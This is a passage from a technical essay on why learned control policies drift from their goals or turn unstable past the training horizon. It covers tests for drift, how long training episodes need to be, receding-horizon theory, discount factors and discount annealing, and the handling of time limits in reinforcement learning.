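In both cases, the least accurate network came to rest furthest from the target. Among the others, better imitation did not reliably bring the resting point closer. For least effort, the four-layer network was more accurate than the two-layer one but rested more than twice as far away. A near-optimal objective value during the flight did not ensure a close resting point either. The two-layer network for least time came within 1 percent of the best possible value but then settled 3 centimetres from the target.

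The actions recorded at the target seem to matter more. Every optimal flight ended there, but with different thrusts, so the data contained many conflicting actions for that one state. When Tailor and Izzo changed the range of starting positions for other reasons, the average of these actions moved closer to the hovering action, and the vehicle then consistently settled much closer to the target.

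In a companion paper, *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018) replaced the recorded action at the target with the exact hovering action. The resting points were still between 0.001 and 0.01 units from the target. They removed this offset by calculating the resting point and shifting the coordinates. This works for a known vehicle with a fixed weight. If the vehicle picked up a load, it would need more thrust to hover and would again rest away from the target.

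Some of these networks also approached their resting points slowly. The one-layer network for least effort took 2.7 seconds to get within 0.1 of its resting point in every state variable, 5.2 seconds to get within 0.01 and 8.9 seconds to get within 0.001. A test that stopped soon after arrival would have measured the wrong final position.

A training horizon did not cause these offsets, because the networks copied known actions instead of maximising a return. Their training data had a similar gap, though, because each flight ended when the vehicle arrived. The networks therefore had many examples of how to reach the target and hardly any of how to stay there.

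### Patterns after the last training step

Neural cellular automata can behave in very different ways after the training length when training does not account for later steps. In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, the 2020 article better known as *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, the same basic procedure produced patterns that later decayed, overgrew or persisted. The article describes the remedy as making the target picture an attractor, a state the system returns to from nearby states.

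Training on longer runs takes more memory, because the learning method has to store every intermediate step. Starting new runs from a pool of earlier end states avoids this problem. A grid that goes through the pool ten times has grown for ten training runs, but the program never has to store more than one run at once.

A pattern that persists doesn't necessarily recover from damage. When the experimenters cut pieces out of finished patterns, some regrew and others didn't, although the models had the same training settings. The experimenters then trained new models, erasing random circles from some of the grids before each training step. These models repaired damage much better, including rectangular cuts that weren't part of their training. The article's animations show that the problem occurs and that the remedy can work, but the article gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how common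 the problem is or how reliable the remedy is.

### How to test for drift

The quickest test is a single calculation of the simulated system's speed exactly at the goal, |f(x, π(x))|. If the speed is not zero, the goal is not an equilibrium. Dividing the speed by the rate at which the loop returns to its equilibrium gives an estimate of how far the system will drift. In the invented example with the slow departure, both numbers were 0.00001 per step, so the estimate is one unit. With a return rate of 0.01, the same speed would mean an offset of 0.001 units.

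A root-finding program can then locate the equilibrium, as Tailor and Izzo did. It should start from several states, because a loop can have more than one equilibrium. If the policy has a memory, the program must also find values at which the memory stops changing. If the designer has a simulator but no equations, the program can look for states that one simulated step leaves unchanged.

The eigenvalues tell whether the system would stay at the resting point. For a loop dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), Izzo and colleagues compute them from the matrix

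A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x).

The first term comes from the uncontrolled system and the second from the policy. Standard machine-learning software can compute the policy's derivatives exactly. All 27 quadcopter networks checked this way were stable, and their slowest deviations took between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds to shrink to a tenth of their original size. If the goal is not an equilibrium, the designer has to evaluate A at the actual resting point, because the eigenvalues at the goal would not determine whether the loop is stable.

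Eigenvalues describe only how the modelled loop responds to small deviations. A delay between measurement and action can make a stable loop unstable, and for the quadcopter networks the delay needed to do so ranged from 0.022 to 0.14 seconds. The one-layer networks, which were the least accurate, tolerated the longest delays. For larger deviations, it helps to map where the system goes from many states. Stovold and colleagues did this for a cellular automaton by compressing its states to two dimensions, running the rule for a few steps from points across that plane and drawing the direction of movement. Their map shows that a damaged blue gecko can end up green because damage can push it into a region from which every path leads to the green state.

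Longer runs are still necessary, because calculations can leave out features of the real system. But doubling the test length is often not enough. Suppose the system leaves the goal for an equilibrium one unit away and covers 63 percent of the distance in T seconds. After t seconds, its error is 1 − e^(−t/T). A test that lasts L seconds and counts errors above h will therefore detect the departure only if

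T < L / ln(1/(1 − h)).

This gives the following upper limits on T:

| Length of test | Errors above 0.4 | Errors above 0.2 | Errors above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 31 s | 72 s | 312 s |
| 80 seconds | 157 s | 359 s | 1,560 s |

At the peg's step length, the invented slow departure has a T of 200 seconds. A 16-second test would miss it at either of the thresholds Song and colleagues used, and the error would not pass 0.4 until about 102 seconds. Their constrained policy's zero failures therefore rule out fast drift but not drift this slow. The eigenvalues can help in choosing the test length, because the slowest one shows how long the system takes to settle.

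A lower threshold helps as much as a longer run, but noise limits how low it can be set. Averaging many readings reduces the noise. Suppose each reading of the error has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, enough to obscure the slow departure in a single reading at step 8,000. The average over steps 7,001 to 8,000 is still 0.038 higher than the average over steps 3,001 to 4,000. If the noise is independent from step to step, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so the trend is obvious. The averages must keep the sign of the error, which also helps to separate drift, which moves the average, from oscillation, which mostly increases the spread around it.

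Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 0.85 percent failure rate that Song and colleagues found late in training, ten runs would include a failure only about 8 percent of the time, and it takes about 350 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. At a failure rate of 0.06 percent, it takes about 5,000 runs. Zero failures in 8,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04 percent.

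Random sampling is inefficient if the failures come from a few kinds of task. For the peg, an experimenter could test mostly on the stiffest surfaces, where a strong reaction to force errors is most likely to destabilise the loop. The experimenter could also check the same tasks without long simulations by solving for the resting point and its eigenvalues on a grid of stiffnesses and targets.

An experimenter can test whether the training horizon causes the drift by varying it. One could train the peg policy on episodes of 4, 8 and 16 seconds, with several seeds for each, and run all the policies for several minutes. If drift becomes rarer or starts later as the episodes get longer, the horizon is a likely cause. For a policy with memory, one could also stop a run at the end of the training length and continue it twice from the same position, once with the accumulated error intact and once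 with it reset to zero. If the peg drifts only without the reset, the policy's memory causes the drift, not the peg's position.

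## How long a training episode has to be

The obvious remedy for drift is to train on longer episodes, because drift within an episode lowers the return. How much longer the episodes have to be depends mainly on whether the system drifts from the goal at a constant or increasing speed.

### Slow, steady drift

Suppose the system moves away from the goal by v at every step. After k steps the error is vk, so over an episode of N steps it averages about vN/2. If training tolerates an average error of δ, the drift can have any speed up to

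v = 2δ/N.

Doubling the episode halves the fastest drift that training tolerates, but no finite N brings it to zero.

The peg's average penalty was about 0.025 per step, if the return is a plain sum. If all of that came from drift, the peg could move by 0.0000125 per step, or about 0.006 per second. It would be 0.05 from its target at the end of an 8-second episode, 0.1 after 16 seconds and 0.5 after 80. A 16-second test would not have counted the peg as having drifted at either of the experiment's thresholds.

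The error reaches a given size h after hN/(2δ) steps. With δ at 0.025 and h at 0.1, that is 2N steps, twice the length of the training episode. Keeping the peg within 0.1 of its target for an hour would therefore require half-hour episodes, 225 times as long as those in the experiment. No episode length is enough for a controller that is supposed to run indefinitely.

This may be too pessimistic, since δ can shrink as episodes get longer. Steady drift adds vN²/2 to an episode's total error. If the learner can detect any change in the total larger than a fixed amount S, the fastest undetected drift is 2S/N², and doubling the episode length cuts it to a quarter. A fixed S is plausible when most of the noise in the return comes from the approach to the goal, which takes the same time whatever the episode length. When the noise continues throughout the episode, longer episodes help less.

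### Unstable goals

At an unstable goal, by contrast, the error grows by a fixed percentage per step. If it starts at 0.001 and training again tolerates an average error of 0.025, it can grow about 120-fold during an episode of any length. That is 0.12 percent per step over 4,000 steps and 0.06 percent over 8,000, so a longer episode makes the goal less unstable but not stable. In both cases the error is about 0.12 when the episode ends and 1.3 half an episode later.

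*React to Surprises* reports an experiment in which the training horizon was too short to reveal an instability. The task was a standard control problem with a linear system, random noise and a quadratic cost, and training added a learned component to a controller that already stabilised the system. One version of the learned component had no stability guarantee. After 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, its policies had a lower cost than the original controller over the training horizon and appeared to stabilise the system, but they were unstable in longer test runs.

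These calculations take the tolerated error as given. A learner that keeps improving the policy might still find a stable one, depending on which policy is best at the chosen horizon and whether the learner can reach it.

### When the stable policy becomes the best one

A system with one state variable is simple enough to work out in full. Let

x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k),

so that without control the state doubles at every step. The goal is x = 0, and each step costs x² + 10u². The policy is a single number, the gain K, and sets u = −Kx. The closed loop then multiplies the state by 2 − K at every step, so it is stable if K is between 1 and 3. From a start at x = 1, an episode of N steps costs

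J(K) = (1 + 10K²) × [1 + (2 − K)² + (2 − K)⁴ + … + (2 − K)^(2N−2)].

The table gives the gain with the lowest cost and the gain that gradient descent reaches if it starts from K = 0 and takes small steps.

| Steps N | Best gain | State multiplied by | Cost | Gain reached from K = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 19.4 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 31.2 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 0.49 | 31.3 | 1.51 |

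With three steps, the best policy lets the state nearly double each time. A stable gain of 1.5 would cost 30.8. Its control effort in the first step alone costs 22.5, whereas doing nothing for the whole episode costs only 21. With a fourth step, doing nothing costs 85 and the stable gain still costs about 31. The best gain then jumps from 0.1 to 1.5 and hardly changes after that. (With an infinite horizon it is 1.52.)

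The optimum is unstable at N = 3 only because the cost penalises control heavily. If the cost were x² alone, the best gain would be 2 for any episode of at least two steps, and the state would go straight to zero. The peg task's objective doesn't penalise the size of the action, so it gives the policy no such reason to drift away. The three-step policy also lets the state move away from the goal immediately, whereas a drifting controller first holds it near the goal for a while. The example shows how the horizon can determine whether the best policy is stable, which is only part of finite-horizon exploitation.

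Starting episodes from the end states of earlier ones stopped the drift in cellular automata, but it would not help here. Starting from x = 5 instead of x = 1 multiplies the loss for every gain by 25, so the gains still rank in the same order.

### When gradient descent finds it

At N = 4, the stable gain has less than half the cost of any gain near zero, but gradient descent from K = 0 with small steps doesn't reach it. The cost falls to 68.2 at K = 0.21, rises to 69.9 at K = 0.4, then falls to 31.2 at the stable gain. Gradient descent stops at the first local minimum, where the loop multiplies the state by 1.8 at each time step. At N = 5 that minimum is gone, and the cost falls all the way from K = 0 to the stable gain.

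The ridge at N = 4 is low enough that a less careful search would cross it. The slope at K = 0 is −228, so a step size above about 0.0018 takes the first update past the ridge. Random noise in the estimates could have the same effect.

The gap between the two thresholds can be much larger. If the weight on control is 1,000 instead of 10, a stable gain becomes the best one at N = 7, but small-step descent from K = 0 doesn't reach it until N = 33. At N = 32 the descent stops at an unstable gain, even though the stable gain's loss is around 10¹⁵ times lower. No practical learner would behave exactly like this, because losses that large would make its updates erratic. But the calculation shows that a stable gain may be hard to learn even when episodes are long enough to make it optimal.

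### Controllers that re-plan at every step

Control theorists have studied sufficient horizons mostly for model predictive control, which re-plans at every step. In *Constrained Finite Receding Horizon Linear Quadratic Control*, Primbs and Nevistić (1997) studied linear systems with limits on the state and the input. They showed that a model predictive controller with a long enough horizon stabilises such a system and can always find a plan within those limits, even without a condition on the final state. The designer can calculate a sufficient horizon in advance.

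Without limits on the state or input, the calculation is short. Nevistić and Primbs, in *Finite Receding Horizon Linear Quadratic Control*, a companion report, derive stability conditions from the Riccati difference equation, which gives the cost of the best plan one step at a time. In the example system, the best n-step plan from x costs Pₙx², where P₁ = 1 and

Pₙ₊₁ = 1 + 40Pₙ/(Pₙ + 10).

The first four values of Pₙ, from P₁ to P₄, are 1, 4.6, 13.7 and 24.1. A re-planning controller with horizon N multiplies the state by 20/(Pₙ + 10) at each step, where n = N − 1, so the system is stable once Pₙ exceeds 10. The factor is 1.37 for N = 3, 0.84 for N = 4 and 0.59 for N = 5.

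The textbook system that is unstable at N = 5 and stable at N = 7 is a closer match to drift. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl built it so that the controller's main objective conflicts with stability. The cost mainly penalizes a measured output, y = x₂ − ⅔x₁, where x₂ is the previous value of x₁. To hold y at zero, x₁ has to grow by half at every step. A controller with a short horizon can therefore keep y small while the state keeps growing. The cost also includes a small penalty on the state, with a weight of 0.001, which becomes large enough to matter over a longer horizon. The loop at N = 7 is only just stable, and a deviation takes about 63 steps to halve, compared with fewer than two under the infinite-horizon controller.

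For nonlinear systems, *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes* (Grüne, 2007) gives explicit estimates of the horizon needed to guarantee stability. The main assumption is that from every state, some sequence of actions makes the cost per step shrink toward zero. Let γ be a bound on the total cost of that sequence, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost of a single step at the starting state. In Grüne's numerical results, the required horizon is close to γ log γ, which he conjectures is the exact formula. If the controller carries out about half of each plan before planning again, the required horizon falls to about 1.4γ, but the controller reacts more slowly to disturbances.

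The same γ can require very different horizons. Grüne compared four cost bounds, each with γ = 6, in which the cost per step starts at C times the lowest possible value and is then multiplied by σ at every step:

| Initial multiple C | Factor per step σ | Sufficient horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

A shorter horizon is enough if the system can approach the goal without a large initial penalty, even if it approaches slowly. The designer can often make this possible by penalizing control less.

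These horizons are sufficient for every system that satisfies the assumption, so many systems need less. For one two-variable system, Grüne's method gives a horizon of 12, but earlier work had found that 5 is enough. When he halved the weight on control, his estimate also fell to 5. In the example system, γ is 31.3, so the formula gives about 108 steps, although re-planning already works with 4. But the estimate can't be improved much without more information about the system. Under a mild extra condition, Grüne proves that if a horizon fails his test outright, the controller fails to stabilise at least one system that satisfies the assumption. In the system he constructs for the proof, the controller moves back and forth between two states forever.

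### What carries over to a policy trained once

A re-planning controller always plans N steps ahead, but a policy trained on N-step episodes has only a few scored steps left when it acts near the end of one. In the example system, the best three-step plan uses a gain of 0.63 in the first step, 0.18 in the second and zero in the third, because control in the third step takes effort and its benefit would come after the plan ends. The re-planning controller applies only the first step of each plan, so its gain is always 0.63. A policy with a single gain has to use it in all three steps, and the best compromise is 0.10.

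For the single gain, an episode of 32 steps or more is long enough to guarantee that the best gain is stable. A gain that doesn't shrink the state adds at least 1 to the cost at every step, so its total cost over N steps is at least N. The best stable gain has a total cost of 31.3 however long the episode is, so it has the lower cost once N reaches 32. The true threshold is lower, at N = 4.

This argument relies on the policy behaving the same way late in a run as it did early on, which a neural network may not do. Even so, the best policy for a long episode must spend most of its time near the goal. If some stable policy has a total cost of at most S, a policy that spends more than S/c steps at errors costing c or more per step can't be the best one.

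The theorems also assume that the controller finds the best plan every time. Training may stop at a local optimum, as descent did at N = 4, or the policy may lack information it needs. The peg's policy had no direct measurement of the surface's stiffness, and a longer episode would not have supplied one.

There is a practical precedent for using long horizons anyway. According to Song and colleagues, the process industries adopted model predictive control years before theorists explained its stability, and they always made it stable by using a long enough horizon.

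### What longer episodes cost

Song and colleagues object to this remedy for learned policies because it takes extra time and money. Training the peg for 9,000 episodes takes 20 hours of simulated time with 8-second episodes, and would take about 188 days with the half-hour episodes calculated above. A simulator can run much faster than real time, but a physical robot can't. If the designer keeps the total number of steps fixed instead, the learner sees fewer episodes and so fewer of the targets and surfaces the policy has to handle.

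Longer episodes can also make it harder to tell which actions were good. Suppose an action affects only the next ten rewards, and every reward has independent noise of the same size. If the learner credits the action with the sum of the rewards over the next 4,000 steps, the noise in that sum is 20 times as large as in the sum of the ten rewards the action affects, and over 16,000 steps it is 40 times as large. Discounting and learned estimates of future reward reduce this noise, but they also limit how much the learner gains from the extra steps.

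*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports a related trade-off for simulated walking robots. Its safety critic is a network that predicts danger over the next H steps. The robots were trained on flat ground and tested under stronger disturbances on both flat and uneven ground. Increasing H tended to improve success up to a point, but H = 50 tended to do worse than moderate values. The paper attributes the decline to noisier training signals, harder credit assignment and overfitting to the training conditions. Because the experiment varied the critic's prediction horizon, it doesn't directly measure the effect of longer episodes.

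Some methods calculate the gradient by tracing the effect of each action through later simulated steps. In an unstable loop, that effect grows at every step, so the gradient grows too. In the example system, the slope of the cost at K = 0 is −36 for N = 3, −228 for N = 4 and −1,252 for N = 5.

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses two run lengths to deal with this problem. The learner first runs the policy in a learned model of the system to generate varied states, then calculates gradients over short runs from those states. Across ten tasks with eight random seeds each, 20 steps worked well for generating states and 5 for calculating gradients. Much longer gradient runs could make the gradients explode and destabilise learning. A designer may therefore be able to train on states from late in a run without calculating gradients through the whole run.

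A long simulation can also reward the wrong kind of stability. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) analyses models that learn to predict how a system changes over time. In a simplified setting, training on long simulated runs pushes the model towards the stability of the numerical method that advances the simulation, which depends on the method and its time step, not on the real system. Backward Euler, a common method, multiplies a deviation that should grow at rate λ by 1/(1 − λΔt) at each step of length Δt. If λΔt is 3, the factor is −0.5 and the simulated deviation shrinks. The analysis is about learned models, but a policy trained in such a simulator could do well in episodes of any length and still be unstable on the real machine.

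### Longer horizons that did not help

In the career simulation in *Completion vs Optimality*, training length made no difference to the main result. The simulation scores the condition of the bricklayer's knee from 0 to 1 at the end of a 49-year career. The best schedule the researchers calculated leaves the knee at 0.794. At each of the four training lengths, from 13 to 49 years, six to eight of the ten runs settled on the same schedule, which leaves it at 0.523. That score varied by no more than 0.001 between training lengths.

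In the 49-year condition, all eight runs that settled on the poor schedule were already using maximum effort in the first year of the career within the first 1 percent of training. When the researchers started training from a low-effort policy instead, four of ten runs avoided the poor schedule, compared with two of ten before. That is too few runs to show that the change helped. A second simulation, of a 20-season basketball career, gave scores of 0.614, 0.614, 0.648 and 0.615 for training lengths of 7, 10, 15 and 20 seasons.

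This failure is different from drift. The learner works the body too hard from the beginning, and the damage accumulates within the episode, where it lowers the score. As in the example system at N = 4, a better policy exists but the learner settles on a worse one. One more step removed the obstacle in the example, but 36 more years did not remove it for the bricklayer.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) reports a case in which a longer horizon made policies worse. The policies learn from recordings of a robot's movements. The training program takes an action from a recording, picks a state that the robot reached later and treats that state as the action's goal. The "horizon" is the maximum time between the action and that state, not the length of an episode.

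To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the task, Zhou and colleagues had a perfect planner break each test into nearby subgoals. Policies that imitated the recorded actions were much worse at reaching these subgoals when they had trained on more distant goals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also got worse, but the decline was smaller and its size depended on the training objective.

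Zhou and colleagues explain this by how much a goal reveals about the next action. A robot that has to put three objects in place can do so in up to six orders, and the final arrangement doesn't show which object it picked up first. They prove that if neither the system nor the policy that produced the recordings has memory, then, given the current state, a more distant future state never contains more information about the current action than a nearer one. Consistent with this, networks trained on more distant goals chose actions that depended less on the goal and more on the current state, even when the goal was close.

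Zhou and colleagues partly reversed the effect by training the long-horizon policy to match how a short-horizon policy's actions change with the state. The success rate rose from 4 to 30 percent for arranging three cubes and from 40 to 57 percent for arranging two.

Their result is not evidence that longer episodes cause drift, and they did not test whether the robots stayed at their goals. But a policy that responds too weakly to its goal can also settle in the wrong place. Suppose the peg's sideways action is u = α × goal + βx. The peg then rests at α/(1 − β) times the goal, which equals the goal only if α + β = 1. If training on distant goals lowered α by 10 percent and left β unchanged, the peg would rest 10 percent too close to zero.

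## Discounting and time limits: how far ahead the learner looks

A longer episode helps only if the learner takes the extra steps into account when it judges an action. The discount factor γ gives a reward k steps away a weight of γᵏ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. When γ is near 1, the first 1/(1 − γ) steps carry about 63 percent of the total weight. The episode length therefore determines which states the learner gets data from, while the discount factor determines how much of the future counts when it judges an action in those states.

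With Song and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon in the peg experiment was 100 steps, or 0.2 seconds, while an episode lasted 8 seconds. PPO also has a setting called lambda, which controls how soon the learner switches from measured rewards to its own estimate of future reward. With lambda at 0.95, the weight on measured rewards is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.95 at each step, so they count mainly over the first 17 steps, or 0.03 seconds.

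The rest of the episode still matters as training data. Every step starts its own discounted sum, so the policy learns from a step at second 7 how to act in the states that arise then, with whatever error has built up. PPO programs normally give late steps the same weight in an update as early ones. If the learner instead optimised only the discounted return from the first step, step 2,000 would have a weight of about two billionths.

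Discounting reduces the penalty for lasting consequences. If an action leaves the peg 0.01 off target for the remaining 3,500 steps of an episode, this adds 35 to the undiscounted penalty but only 1 to the discounted one. Discounting reduces the penalty for slow drift even more. A steady drift of 0.006 per second adds 100 to the undiscounted penalty over a whole episode, but only about 0.12 to the discounted sum that starts when the peg is on target.

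Even so, the short effective horizon does not make drift more rewarding than correction in this task. To remove a sideways error e, the policy has to change its action by e and keep it there, which incurs a one-time penalty of 0.5e. The error then fades with a time constant of about 22 steps, well inside the effective horizon, and the discounted benefit is about 82e.

### An optimal controller that lets the state grow

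In other tasks, discounting can make the best possible controller unstable. Take the example system, in which the state doubles at every step without control, and let it run forever. The lowest discounted cost from x is Px², where

P = 1 + 40γP/(γP + 10),

and the best controller multiplies the state by 20/(γP + 10) at each step. The loop is stable if γP is above 10. At γP = 10 the equation gives P = 21, so the discount factor has to be above 10/21, or about 0.476.

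| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | State multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.97 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.48 |

At a discount factor of 0.25, the unstable controller's cost grows by a factor of 1.71², or 2.92, each step, while the weight on that cost falls to a quarter of its previous value. Each step therefore adds 0.73 times as much as the one before, and the total from x = 1 is only 6.8. Every stable gain gives a total above 14.6. The unstable controller is the best one for this objective, not just a local optimum, even though no episode ends.

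More generally, a discounted quadratic cost stays finite as long as the state grows by less than a factor of 1/√γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the state can grow by 0.5 percent per step, which at the peg's 500 steps per second is about 12-fold every second. The best controller will usually keep growth well below this limit, but a finite cost doesn't guarantee that.

In the example system a larger discount factor always helps. That is not true in general, as de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, show with a system of two state variables:

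x₁(k+1) = −0.97x₁(k) + 2u(k)

x₂(k+1) = 3.88x₁(k) + 0.97x₂(k) − u(k)

With a cost per step of 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u², the closed loop under the optimal policy is stable for discount factors below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

The equations suggest why. The system is stable without control, so it stays stable when the discount factor is near zero and the controller hardly acts. At a discount factor of 0.05, the controller responds to a positive x₂ with a positive input u, because that lowers x₂ by u at the next step. The same input raises x₁ by 2u, which raises x₂ by 7.76u one step later. The controller gives that later effect only a twentieth of the weight of the earlier one, and the state grows by about 2.6 percent per step, always in the same direction. With a larger discount factor, the delayed effect has enough weight to change the controller's choice.

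These discount factors are far below the ones that practitioners use, and earlier work had already proved that under standard conditions the loop is stable once the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close is hard to tell from general tests. Let c(x) be the cost of the current step and V(x) the lowest total discounted cost from x. One known test is

c(x) > (1 − γ)V(x) for every x except the goal.

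The condition requires the total future cost to be less than the current step's cost times the effective horizon. Since V(x) equals c(x) plus γ times the V of the next state, V then falls at every step, so the state must approach the goal. In the two-variable example, the test confirms stability only when γ is 0.97 or higher.

An even stricter test leaves the control effort out of c(x). de Brusse and colleagues relax that test by adding a term that is large where lightly penalized inputs strongly affect future cost, and the relaxed test confirms stability from 0.30. They also show that the loop is stable if and only if the designer can add a quadratic term to γV so that the sum is positive away from the goal and falls at every step. The condition is exact because the added term may be negative in some directions. A designer who knows the system can compute the eigenvalues instead, but a learner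 may have only an estimate of V.

### Raising the discount factor in stages

Starting with a discount factor near 1 creates a different problem. In the example system, a controller that does nothing has an infinite discounted cost unless the discount factor is below 0.25, and a method that improves the controller in small steps can't compare infinite costs. But with a discount factor below 0.25, even the best discounted controller can fail to stabilize the system. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021) prove this in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* for a system with two state variables, one of which doubles at every step. For any cost weights and any discount factor below 0.25, there is a way for the inputs to act on the system that makes the best discounted controller unstable, even though a stable one exists.

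Their solution, discount annealing, raises the discount factor gradually:

1. Start with a controller that does nothing and a discount factor small enough to keep its cost finite.
2. Improve the controller with policy gradients until its cost at this discount factor is close to the minimum.
3. Keep the controller and search for a larger discount factor at which its cost is between 2.5 and 8 times as high.
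4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the discount factor reaches 1, then improve the controller once more.

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, discounting by γ is equivalent to multiplying the state by √γ at every step without discounting. The best controller for this scaled system has some margin of stability, so it still stabilizes it when the discount factor is slightly higher and the state shrinks slightly less at each step.

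In the example system, suppose the learner starts at 0.2, finds the exact optimum at every stage and always takes the largest increase the rule allows. It then needs five stages:

| Stage | Discount factor | State multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.48 |

The first three controllers would all be unstable on the real system. They are useful because each has a finite cost at the next discount factor, which gives the learner a gradient to follow.

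For linear systems, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the procedure returns a stable and nearly optimal controller. It needs only simulated runs of finite length, and the total amount of simulation grows at most polynomially with quantities that describe the system. The proven upper bound on the number of stages is very loose, about 100 million for the example system.

The guarantee for smooth nonlinear systems is weaker because it covers only starting states close to the equilibrium and requires the simulator to shrink the state artificially at every step, which a physical machine can't do. The method did better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. On a simulated cart with a pole to balance, it found a stabilising controller within nine rounds in all 20 trials. The final controllers brought the system back from any state within a distance of 0.70 to 0.78 of the equilibrium, compared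 with 0.703 for the optimal controller for the linearised system. When training began from states about 0.75 away, some trials failed because the state diverged.

Discount annealing addresses only one of the ways a policy can lose a goal. Every controller in the method has the form u = Kx, and the system stays at the goal when the input is zero, so the goal is an equilibrium from the beginning. The method makes that equilibrium stable, but it wouldn't move a displaced equilibrium back to the goal.

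Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising the discount factor may not be enough when a system can revisit the same states forever, as it does when a policy holds it at a goal. In their example, moving from state 1 to state 2 gives a reward of −1, moving back gives γ, and leaving for good from state 2 gives −1. Starting from state 1, cycling forever has a discounted return of −1 and leaving has −1 − γ. The discounted learner therefore keeps cycling, although it loses 1 − γ in undiscounted reward on every round trip and its total undiscounted loss grows without limit.

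The reward for moving back in this example equals the discount factor, so changing the discount factor also changes the task. This makes the example less damaging than it looks. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, the learner leaves once the discount factor is above about 0.966. A large enough discount factor therefore works for this task, although no value below 1 works for all tasks.

Noise often makes a discount factor of 1 impossible, because random disturbances that never stop keep adding cost, and the undiscounted total is infinite under every policy. Discounting avoids this, as does averaging the cost per step. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, study what discounting can guarantee in such systems, including nonlinear ones. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the state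 keeps returning to a region around the goal with high probability, and any failure comes late on average. The same holds for nearly optimal policies, but the region is larger. The proof assumes that some policy can keep the extra cost of a bad start bounded, and that the state can't stay far from the goal at a low cost.

Moldenhauer and colleagues borrow an analogy from earlier work, in which a robot walking on randomly rough ground is certain to fall eventually but keeps returning to its walking postures until then. This property is called recurrence, and it is a weaker guarantee than stability because it allows the state to leave a region and come back. For such a system, the expected time until failure is a more useful measure than whether it ever fails.

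### What happens at the time limit

A learner that estimates future reward needs an assumption about what follows the end of an episode. In the simplest method, it updates its estimate for a state toward the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. If the episode ends because the robot has fallen over, no more reward follows and the learner adds nothing for the next state, but if a timer has run out, the robot could have continued and received more reward.

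*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of treating the time limit on a small grid. Two goals, with rewards of 50 and 20, sit in opposite corners. Each move gives a reward of −1 and staying put gives 0. An episode starts at a random cell and lasts at most three steps.

| Treatment of the time limit | Added to the last reward | Learned behaviour |
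|---|---|---|
| A real end | Nothing | Heads for the nearest goal, even without time to reach it |
| A real end, with the remaining time as an input | Nothing | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put |
| An interruption | γ × the estimated value of the last state | Heads for the goal worth 50 |

The same cell is sometimes followed by more reward and sometimes by none. Without the remaining time as an input, the learner can't tell the two cases apart, so it settles on an average. In the robot tasks, this problem often appeared only after some training, because the robots reached the time limit more often once they fell less.

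The remaining time is the right input when the task actually stops at step N, but it also lets the policy time its behavior to exploit the end of the episode. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, the policy learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. The robot would generally have fallen if the simulation had continued, so training rewarded the policy for abandoning a sustainable motion.

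For a controller that has to keep running, Pardo and colleagues recommend the third treatment, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. They trained policies for Hopper and Walker, a two-legged robot, on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on 1,000-step episodes. They also report that a policy trained on 200-step episodes kept Hopper hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

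That is 5,000 times the training length, and it is strong evidence that short episodes need not lead to later failure. The average scores are less informative because they don't show how many of the policies lasted. They are also discounted sums with a discount factor of 0.99, so a fall after the first thousand steps would hardly change them. Hopper's task also differs from holding a goal because a fall ends the episode. Many early policies fall, so training contains plenty of examples of failure, whereas slow drift may never appear in the training data.

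If the estimated value at the cut-off is accurate, the episode length no longer limits how far ahead the learner looks. In the example system, even one-step episodes would then lead to the infinite-horizon controller. But the discount factor still sets a limit, and at 0.25 that controller would be just as unstable as before.

The treatment of the time limit matters more when the effective horizon is long relative to the episode. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the cut-off falls within that horizon for a third of the steps in a 300-step episode, but for only 2.5 percent of the steps in the peg's 4,000-step episodes. Treating the time limit better would therefore probably change little for the peg.

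In 2018, Gym, then a standard collection of training tasks, reported time limits to the learner as real ends by default. To use partial-episode bootstrapping, Pardo and colleagues had to remove Gym's time-limit code and modify PPO. Gymnasium, Gym's successor, reports real ends and time limits as separate signals, but the training program still has to use them correctly.

### When the estimate beyond the cut-off is wrong

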